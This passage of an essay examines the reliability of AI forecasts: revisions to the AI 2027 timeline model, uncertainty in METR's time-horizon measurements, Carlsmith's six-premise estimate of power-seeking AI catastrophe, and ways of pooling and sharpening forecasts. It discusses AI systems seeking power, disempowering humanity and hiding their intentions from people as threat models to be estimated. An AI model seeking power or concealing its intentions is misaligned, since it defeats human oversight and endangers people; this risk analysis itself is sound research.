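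The change from the old model to the new one illustrates structural uncertainty. The old model gave a 50% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive by its median date, and the new model gives a 9% chance of arrival by that date. The squared change is 0.17, about two thirds of the squared movement a rational forecaster should expect over the whole life of a question that starts at 50%. Most of the change came from the team learning about its own model. A range meant to cover everything the team didn't know would have had to allow for such discoveries.

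Lifland's personal forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the earlier model's forecast of December 2028 after its first update, because he expected to find unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He has adjusted the new model's output for the full automation of coding in the same way, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This widened the gap between the median and the 90th percentile from about 31 years to about 52.

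Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He also tried replacing only the superexponential trend with steady doubling, which delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With steady doubling at the faster recent pace, the date was 2030.

The model is also least trustworthy at the late end of the range. The team's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has, and METR's trend began in 2019. Yet many simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, and the team acknowledges that the model is more likely to diverge from reality the further it extrapolates.

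### How well do we know the time horizon?

All of this assumes that METR's measurements are roughly right. METR gives an AI system about 230 tasks that take skilled humans from a second to more than 20 hours, and usually lets it try each one eight times. METR then assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 50% of the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

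METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) examined how much modelling choices affect time horizon estimates. It followed the discovery that the fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The assumed shape can also give a lower score to a system that is strictly better. The formula treats failure on a very short task as almost impossible, but AI systems do occasionally fail at such tasks. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

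These are some of the alternatives METR tried for Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard result was 11 hours 59 minutes:

| Alternative | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Only tasks METR hasn't published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Replacing the formula with other reasonable curves lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 35%. Most of the alternatives gave lower estimates, so the published figure for this model may be too high, though METR stresses that the correction for task lengths is very uncertain.

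Task lengths are uncertain because METR often has to estimate how long people would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people's actual times were available for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The March analysis found that 80% of the estimates are probably within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best systems.

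METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of this. Its confidence intervals, often a factor of two in either direction, reflect how much the result would change if it sampled differently from its existing tasks. They can't account for types of work that those tasks leave out. As METR (2026) wrote in January, many people overstate the precision of its time horizon estimates.

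Errors of this size have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. Cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which is three and a half months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. An error that affects only recent systems also changes the trend slightly. If today's horizon estimates were 40% too high and those from two years ago were right, the correct doubling time would be 95 days instead of the measured 89.

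### From 16 hours to a year of work

METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 197 days since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives its highest published horizon, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as at least 16 hours at 50% success, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow from 16 hours by a factor of 125, which is about seven doublings.

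| Assumption | Years at 89 days per doubling | Years at 197 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 hours to one work-year | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Starting at 8.5 hours instead | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Starting at 55 hours instead | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Requiring three work-years instead | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The choice between the faster and slower trends changes the date by about two years. Moving from one end of the measurement interval (8.5 hours) to the other (55 hours) changes it by eight months on the faster trend and a year and a half on the slower one. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds five months on the faster trend and ten on the slower one.

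If the two trends are equally likely and METR's interval is a 95% range for the horizon's logarithm, measurement error contributes an average variance of about 0.08 square years within each trend, while the difference between the trends contributes 1.06. More than 90% of the variance therefore comes from not knowing which trend will hold. A forecaster who picked one trend would leave that part out, even if they carefully simulated the measurement error.

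Tripling the threshold is also a mild test, because people who use these models disagree about it by much more. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half and Lifland's of ten years differ by a factor of 80, which moves the forecast by a year and a half at the faster pace and nearly three and a half years at the slower one. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a month would be enough or whether the milestone needs 100 years, a gap that moves the forecast by two and a half and five and a half years, respectively.

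Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio persists, requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds about ten months to the forecast at the faster pace and 22 at the slower one.

All these variations assume that the horizon keeps doubling at one of two steady rates and that an AI with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks can do the job. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 89 days, the one-year threshold would be 1.3 years away instead of 1.7. If progress levelled off below that threshold, AI would never reach it.

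### Does a narrow model still beat intuition?

The AI Futures Project's main defence is that people who don't model still have to guess, and that "vibes" plus a model are better than vibes alone. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that people who ignore a forecast still rely on a model. Someone who carries on with their career as planned is relying on one in which AI won't change much soon, and nobody can inspect it. The essay's author distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but still found the rest of the AI 2027 model useful.

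The events of 2025 support part of this defence. Because the team published its code, outsiders could find a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months and other faults that shifted it by well over a year. They could not have checked Kokotajlo's intuition in this way. Zvi argues similarly in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a detailed wrong answer is how one gets thoughtful criticism.

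But criticism improves the next version too late to help people who relied on the first one, and almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Anyone who took the simpler model's 55% chance by the end of 2027 at face value was using a number that its developers soon cut nearly in half.

Whether the narrow model is more accurate than intuition depends on how likely its structure is to be right. Return to the invented models centred on 2030 and 2040, and suppose a third forecaster has only a vague hunch, a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 10 years. These are the average log scores, where lower is better:

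| Forecast | If the 2030 model is right | If the 2040 model is right | If each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 model alone | 2.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Vague hunch | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Both models, equally weighted | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The 2030 model alone is better than the hunch only if it has at least an 84% chance of being right. Few modellers would claim that much, and the AI Futures Project says that nobody should trust its model completely. Modelling is still worthwhile in this example, because the best forecast uses both models, but it is a mistake to present one model's range as the whole uncertainty.

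Real intuition may cover a narrower range of dates than the hunch in this example, and it may be centred on the wrong date. A simple extrapolation of trends beat the individual forecasters over the persuasion tournament's 38 resolved questions, which is some evidence in favour of models. But it supports simple extrapolation more than simulations with nine or more inputs, many of them guesses. Part of Titotal's objection to the AI 2027 models is that every added part needs its own justification, and that complexity can hide the assumption that produces the answer.

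Titotal concludes that even AI 2027's broad ranges severely understate the uncertainty, and recommends plans that would work however AI develops. The AI 2027 team agrees about the plans but replies that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or taking seriously the AI executives who expect human-level systems within a few years, and these call for very different plans. This is a good reason to keep using numbers, but not to treat the model's own percentiles as final.

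Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential timeline models and keep comparing their forecasts with events, as researchers do in climate modelling and macroeconomics. This would help most if they built models with different structures. The AI Futures Project notes that extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it rivals the world economy gives a date around the end of 2031, close to its own model's. But both methods assume that a recent trend will continue for years. If models agree because they share an assumption, the variance between them will be small even when that assumption is poorly supported.

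## Catastrophe estimates built from several steps

Some forecasters estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would have to happen first, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. For three steps, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, so any error must come from the probabilities people assign or from their choice of steps.

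### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that can plan and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal.

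In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters estimate the probability of the same six premises. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions and updated their answers. The table gives their median for each premise beside Carlsmith's number. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and each running product is that probability multiplied by all those above it.

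| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
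| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new probabilities for the premises. Small changes could account for the increase, since adding eight percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 10.3%. Subtracting eight lowers it to 2.3%. His own low and high values for the premises gave products from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

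The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They differ most on whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of human control. Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but he thinks a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble. He regards the sixth premise as largely a philosophical question. Replacing the superforecasters' probability for that premise with his 95% would raise their product for all six premises to only 0.5%.

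### How uncertainty spreads through a product

Carlsmith gives a premise a 40% probability, but he could easily have said 20% or 60%. To see how this doubt affects the product, suppose a forecaster can't decide whether each of two premises has a 10% or a 90% chance of being true.

A coin can represent each of the two premises, with heads meaning that the premise is true. A forecaster draws both coins from a bag in which half the coins land heads 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. The catastrophe happens if both coins land heads.

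| Coins drawn | Chance of drawing them | Chance of two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10% | 25% | 1% |
| One of each | 50% | 9% |
| Both 90% | 25% | 81% |

The median chance of two heads is 9%. The mean is 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% + 0.25 × 81% = 25%, which is also what she gets by calling each premise 50% and multiplying. The median is far lower because one low probability makes the product low, and multiplying by another probability, however high, can't raise it.

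In *Dissolving AI Risk*, the health economist Bates applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums on AI risk and effective altruism to assume that someone builds human-level AI and then rate six steps.

| Step, given the ones above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe ones much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
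| Nobody deliberately sets the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. Bates also ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or more. Bates presents the headline figure of 1.6% as the community's best guess after allowing for uncertainty.

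The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, taking the nth root of their product, where n is the number of probabilities, and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives a lot of weight to probabilities near zero. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

The 18.7% is higher than the 9.6% because Bates had averaged the answers to each step as odds too, and for most steps that produces a higher figure than an ordinary average. Uncertainty about the premises doesn't explain the difference, because when a simulation draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however widely the answers vary.

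Drawing the steps independently lowered the result, though. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and the simulation lost this correlation by taking each step from a different person. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was about 17.3%. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to such correlations. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

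### The mean is the probability

If the forecaster plays the coin game many times, drawing new coins each time, she will see two heads in 25% of games. A ticket that pays $100 for two heads is therefore worth $25. Someone who priced it by the median would sell it for $9, and someone who used the geometric mean of odds would sell it for about $13, so both would lose money.

The same reasoning holds for an event that can happen only once. The probability of a catastrophe is the mean of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. If Bates's simulations described the real possibilities, the probability of catastrophe would be 9.6%, even though most of the simulated worlds were much safer. Reporting the median instead would be a form of overconfidence, because it moves the estimate towards zero without any evidence that we live in one of the low-risk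 worlds.

Bates defends the geometric mean as one reasonable summary, but puts more weight on the advice to look at the whole distribution. Knowing the distribution is useful when one can learn more before acting. Suppose two heads would cost $100 million and a precaution that prevents the loss costs $15 million. At a 25% risk, the precaution is worth buying. But if an inspector could first identify the coins, it would be worth buying only if both were 90% coins. The expected cost, including losses in the cases where one goes without the precaution, would fall from $15 million to $8.5 million. The inspection is therefore worth up to $6.5 million, whereas it would be worth nothing if the risk were known to be 25%.

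For AI, the equivalent would be research into whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. Bates found that this question best distinguished the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones. The distribution records how 42 forum readers disagreed, and it isn't clear that it means much more than that.

### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, thinks people shouldn't estimate risks this way at all. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, compared with 74% on prediction markets.

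Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. He first objects that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the later stages. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the last two stages should be well above 50%. Those chances would need to be about 86% each to match the market.

In the coin game, this is the difference between drawing the coins separately and drawing a matched pair. If both coins are always the same kind, heads on the first raises the chance of heads on the second from 50% to 82%, and the chance of two heads is 41% instead of 25%. With six matching coins, the chance of six heads is 27%, but multiplying six 50% chances together would give 1.6%.

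The second complaint is that people hesitate to give a step a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a fuller statement of the argument, warns that the mistake is especially tempting for people who have read about overconfidence. They know that things people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they say 80% to be safe. If 90% was right, the harm grows with every step:

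| Steps | Product at 90% each | Product at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% |
| 12 | 28% | 7% |

The cautious forecaster with twelve steps ends up 93% sure that the catastrophe won't happen, when she should be 72% sure. Her underconfidence about each step makes her overconfident about the conclusion. Correcting every probability in a chain for the overconfidence found in laboratory studies could therefore make the final estimate worse.

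The third complaint is that a catastrophe might happen by a route that isn't on the list. Carlsmith agrees. For example, a company might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, and he leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, agrees in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low.

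Carlsmith's main reply is that a short argument can hide the same problem. Someone who says "20%" may not have noticed how many separate things have to go wrong. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he doesn't see it as a solution to stop breaking claims into parts. He also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep the versions consistent.

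A better check is to ask the same people for both kinds of estimate. Bates's respondents gave 23.2% when asked directly, compared with 18.7% from multiplying their averages. For those who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The superforecasters gave 1% for all of Carlsmith's premises being true, five times the product of their medians. The direct estimate was higher in all three comparisons, as Yudkowsky would expect. But multiplying the medians of a group doesn't give the median of its members' own products, so some of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic. None of the comparisons shows that the direct answers are more accurate.

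Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make a product too high. If the right number for one step is 1%, a forecaster who won't go below 10% makes the whole estimate at least ten times too high. Breaking survival into steps, rather than catastrophe, tends to raise the estimated risk. Someone who thinks humanity will survive only if six things go well, and gives each a 65% chance, gets a 7.5% chance of survival. The direction of the error depends on which outcome the forecaster has broken into steps, so it makes sense to try both and ask why the answers differ. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning in stages, but that would leave people with direct guesses, which are much harder for others to criticise.

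### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful estimate assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote down what happens when one drops that assumption:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe. Suppose a report puts its probability at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term, for a sound argument, is about one in a billion, and the second, for a flawed one, is one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

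Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed is, if anything, too low. They cite a statistical model suggesting that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built on it and in the calculations. The AI 2027 forecasts had problems of the last two kinds, with a disputed growth curve in the model and a bug in the code.

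Some estimates of AI risk are small enough for this to matter. The least worried sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave a final probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table applies the formula to that estimate and to two larger ones, assuming a 5% chance that the argument behind each is flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Stated risk 0.0001% | Stated risk 5% | Stated risk 99% |
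|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0006% | 4.75% | 94.05% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 4.80% | 94.10% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 5.25% | 94.55% |
| 50% | 2.50% | 7.25% | 96.55% |

In every row, the one-in-a-million estimate rises, by a factor of between 6 and 25,000, and the 99% estimate falls. To stay near one in a million, the sceptic would have to believe that the chance of a flaw in their argument, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is no more than about one in a million. Similarly, someone whose argument for doom has a 5% chance of being wrong can't be 99% sure of doom unless they think it is nearly as likely if the argument is wrong.

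A 5% estimate like Carlsmith's changes little in the table, but a 5% chance of a flaw is low for an argument about technology that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and says he tried to allow for this in his numbers. If the chance of a flaw were 50%, a stated 5% risk could become anything from 2.5% to 52.5%, depending on the risk if the argument is flawed.

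The formula doesn't provide that last number, which Ord and colleagues say is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. One option is to use the probability one would have given before hearing the argument. A sceptic who expects the world to go on much as before might say 0.01%, while someone who thinks that creating anything smarter than humans is dangerous by default might say 50%. With a 5% chance of a flaw in the one-in-a-million estimate, the sceptic would end up at 0.0006% and the other person at 2.5%, so they would still disagree by a factor of about 4,000.

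A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps more than refining that number. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only one time in a million. But arguments about AI are rarely so independent. For example, someone might argue that companies won't release dangerous systems and that governments would stop them if they did. If both claims assume that people will recognise the danger in time, an AI that hides its intentions could make both false.

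## Combining forecasts that are narrow one by one

Many published AI forecasts are pools, which combine the answers of dozens or thousands of people. Pooling can produce a range that is too wide when the individual forecasts are calibrated, and about right when they are all too narrow. For example, two colleagues who are each sure of a different decade are both overprecise, but averaging their probabilities gives a range that covers both decades.

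### Why averaging widens a forecast

The usual way to combine date distributions is to average the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does. Hora proved in 2004 that the average of two different calibrated forecasts can't itself be calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) built on this in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proving that the average is underconfident if the forecasters are calibrated but sometimes differ.

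Their proof uses the probability each forecaster gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across her forecasts. The pool's probability is the average of its members' probabilities, so if one member has 0.9 and another has 0.3, the pool has 0.6. Averaging pulls the probabilities towards the middle, which is the same pattern that appears when ranges are too wide.

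Averaging forecasts widens the range, which helps when the individual ranges are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why simple averages do so well in practice. But averaging adds width only where forecasters disagree. If a hundred forecasters all give a range of 2030 to 2032, their combined forecast will have the same range.

### Averaging years instead of probabilities

Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curves are centred two units apart. Averaging the probabilities gives a variance of 1 within the curves plus 1 between their centres, so the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

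The alternative is to average quantiles, the dates that the forecasts give for each probability. For example, the pool's 10% date is the average of the two 10% dates, and its median is the average of the two medians. In this example the result is a bell curve halfway between the two forecasts, with a standard deviation of 1. Its 80% range is 2.6 units wide, compared with 3.7 for the averaged probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give the same mean and the quantile average always has the lower variance.

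The width of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If their centres were ten units apart, averaging probabilities would give a standard deviation of 5.1, but averaging quantiles would still give 1. Each forecaster would have given a chance of about one in 10,000 to the quantile average's whole 80% range.

Which method is better depends on how large the forecasters' errors really are, and on whether they make the same ones. This table gives the standard deviation that someone who saw both bell curves, and knew nothing else about the answer, ought to use:

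| Forecasters' real errors | Correct standard deviation |
|---|---|
| As large as they claim, independent | 0.71 |
| 1.41 times as large, independent | 1.00 |
| Twice as large, independent | 1.41 |
| Twice as large, with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.73 |

If the forecasters are calibrated and know different things, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast that is too wide, and averaging their probabilities gives one that is wider still. If their real errors are twice what they claim, averaging probabilities gives exactly the right width. If they also share some of their mistakes, both methods give forecasts that are too narrow.

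Real experts seem to be closer to the lower rows. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions with known answers from their own fields. Only 26% of the experts passed a statistical test of calibration. The averaged probabilities failed that test in two studies and the averaged quantiles in 28, while a perfectly calibrated pool would fail in two or three by chance. But each study had only about twelve questions, so the test could easily miss ranges that are slightly too wide.

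Cooke still recommends averaging quantiles for interpolation. For example, if experts have estimated a pollutant's sideways spread at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, averaging the quantiles is a sensible way to estimate the spread at 15. The two distributions describe different quantities, so the gap between them isn't a disagreement.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities looks like the safer default for the date of human-level AI, because their ranges are probably too narrow and they mostly rely on the same evidence. It may be less suitable for next year's benchmark scores. The 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey contained the benchmark results 81% of the time, so averaging those forecasters' probabilities would probably have produced ranges that were too wide.

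### Sharpening a single probability

Averages of single probabilities can also be underconfident. The usual correction is to sharpen the pooled probability by moving it away from 50%, which forecasters often call extremising. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, replace the pooled probability *p* with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

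This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2.5, 70% becomes 89% and 30% becomes 11%.

"Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme" (Baron et al., 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The first reason is random error. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a careless forecaster can be at most one point too high but dozens of points too low, so errors pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem, but not the second one. People who know they have seen only part of the evidence keep their forecasts closer to 50%, and neither the mean nor the median combines the evidence they each have.

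Baron and colleagues tested this on data from the first year of a forecasting tournament about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score over 80 questions with two possible answers each. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise.

| Pool | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
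|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert half needed more sharpening, as expected if each of them had seen less of the evidence. After sharpening, their mean was more accurate than the experts'. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the team chose *a* using the same questions it used to measure the improvement. A companion paper by Satopää and colleagues also found that sharpening helped on geopolitical questions. But the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that somebody has to choose how much to sharpen. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

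### Why sharpening may fail for AI risk

With the experts' value of 2.43, a pooled 5% risk of extinction would become 0.08%. Few people would accept such a large reduction based on questions about Italian politics, and there are good reasons not to.

Moving a combined forecast away from 50% makes sense if people who lack evidence drift towards 50%. But someone who knows little about a rare event will usually start from how often such events happen. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that a combined forecast should be moved away from the base rate the forecasters started from. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecaster adjusting a 30% forecast of rain there should raise it towards 40%, even though that brings it closer to 50%.

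This is what happens to a pooled 5% when *a* is 2 and the starting point varies:

| Shared starting point | Sharpened estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.3% |

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues note in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021) that the base rate is usually unknown in practice. Much of the disagreement about AI-caused extinction is over the base rate, so sharpening could move the estimate up or down.

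The case for sharpening also depends on people having different evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share information, the pooled forecast should be sharpened less, and sometimes it should be moved back towards the base rate. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration probably had little private evidence to combine. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence in the individual forecasts can also reduce or reverse the need for sharpening.

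Even if we knew which direction to adjust a pooled forecast, we would need resolved questions to choose how much to adjust it. Hanea and colleagues tuned a similar formula on forecasts of whether social science findings would replicate, and they point out that nobody can do this tuning without known outcomes. Their best setting turns 60% into 77%, but it would turn a 5% extinction risk into about one in a million. Correcting date distributions also requires known outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a way to correct an averaged distribution that is too wide, but its settings have to come from past forecasts and outcomes. AI forecasters have no such record for human-level AI, so it seems better to leave their pooled estimates unsharpened and explain how they were pooled.

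### One survey, several pools

The choice of pooling method also matters for the surveys of AI researchers. Adamczewski compared mean and median pooling on the 2023 survey for six milestones, including HLMI and FAOL. The median gave a more concentrated distribution for all six. Its probabilities are lower than the mean's for early dates, because a few people give those dates high probabilities, and higher for late dates, because a few people doubt that the milestone will arrive even centuries from now.

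The early part of this pattern is visible in the raw answers of people who gave probabilities for set years, which don't depend on fitted curves:

| Milestone | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

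The same researchers therefore give FAOL within 20 years a chance of 12% or 2%, depending on who does the pooling.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses the median and runs from a 20% chance in 2048 to an 80% chance in 2103, a span of 55 years, compared with 79 years for the mean forecast of HLMI. Some of the difference comes from merging the answers about HLMI and FAOL rather than from pooling. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same answer. He suspected that this was a theorem, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions. The paper also shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated, which AI researchers may not be.

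Median pooling can hide disagreement between forecasters, as an extreme case shows. If 101 forecasters are each certain of a different year from 2030 to 2130, the mean pool has an 80% range from 2040 to 2120. The median pool puts all its probability on 2080, because the cumulative probability stays at zero through 2079 and jumps to 100% when the 51st forecaster's year arrives.

The geometric mean of odds, the method behind Bates's 1.6%, gives extreme answers much more weight than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The larger drop is appropriate if the person who said 0.1% knows something, but the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* prefers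 the ordinary mean when one doesn't know which expert to trust.

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers are, so using it on survey data requires replacing zeros with small positive numbers. Suppose nine people say 10% and one says 0%. The ordinary mean is 9%. The geometric mean of odds is 8.0% if the zero is replaced with 1%, 5.2% with 0.01%, and 3.4% with one in a million. Adamczewski found that for HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds you get by moving every answer below about 10% or above about 90% to the nearer limit. He considers this an extreme degree of distrust, given that the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

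The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Pooling them with an ordinary mean gives about 10%, while using the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Anyone who calls the pooled estimate overconfident therefore needs to specify which one they mean.

How to judge the width of an AI forecast depends on whether it comes from one person or a pool, and on how the pool was combined. The typical researcher's 45-year range for HLMI is roughly one person's, so the laboratory findings about narrow ranges apply to it directly. The mean forecast already includes the researchers' disagreement, so widening it by the same factor as an individual's range would partly correct the same fault twice. A median forecast leaves out much of that disagreement, so its narrowness is weak evidence of how sure the researchers are as a group.

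## The case for widening, and by how much

Averaging forecasts widens them only as far as the forecasters disagree. If nearly everyone's range is too narrow, widening each range is a more direct remedy. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) makes a general case for being less certain about AI timelines. He doesn't say how much wider any particular range should be, but calibration research offers a way to calculate it.

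### Ord's argument

In a March 2026 essay, Ord, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, mainly argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because it is roughly the deadline by which people's plans need to pay off.

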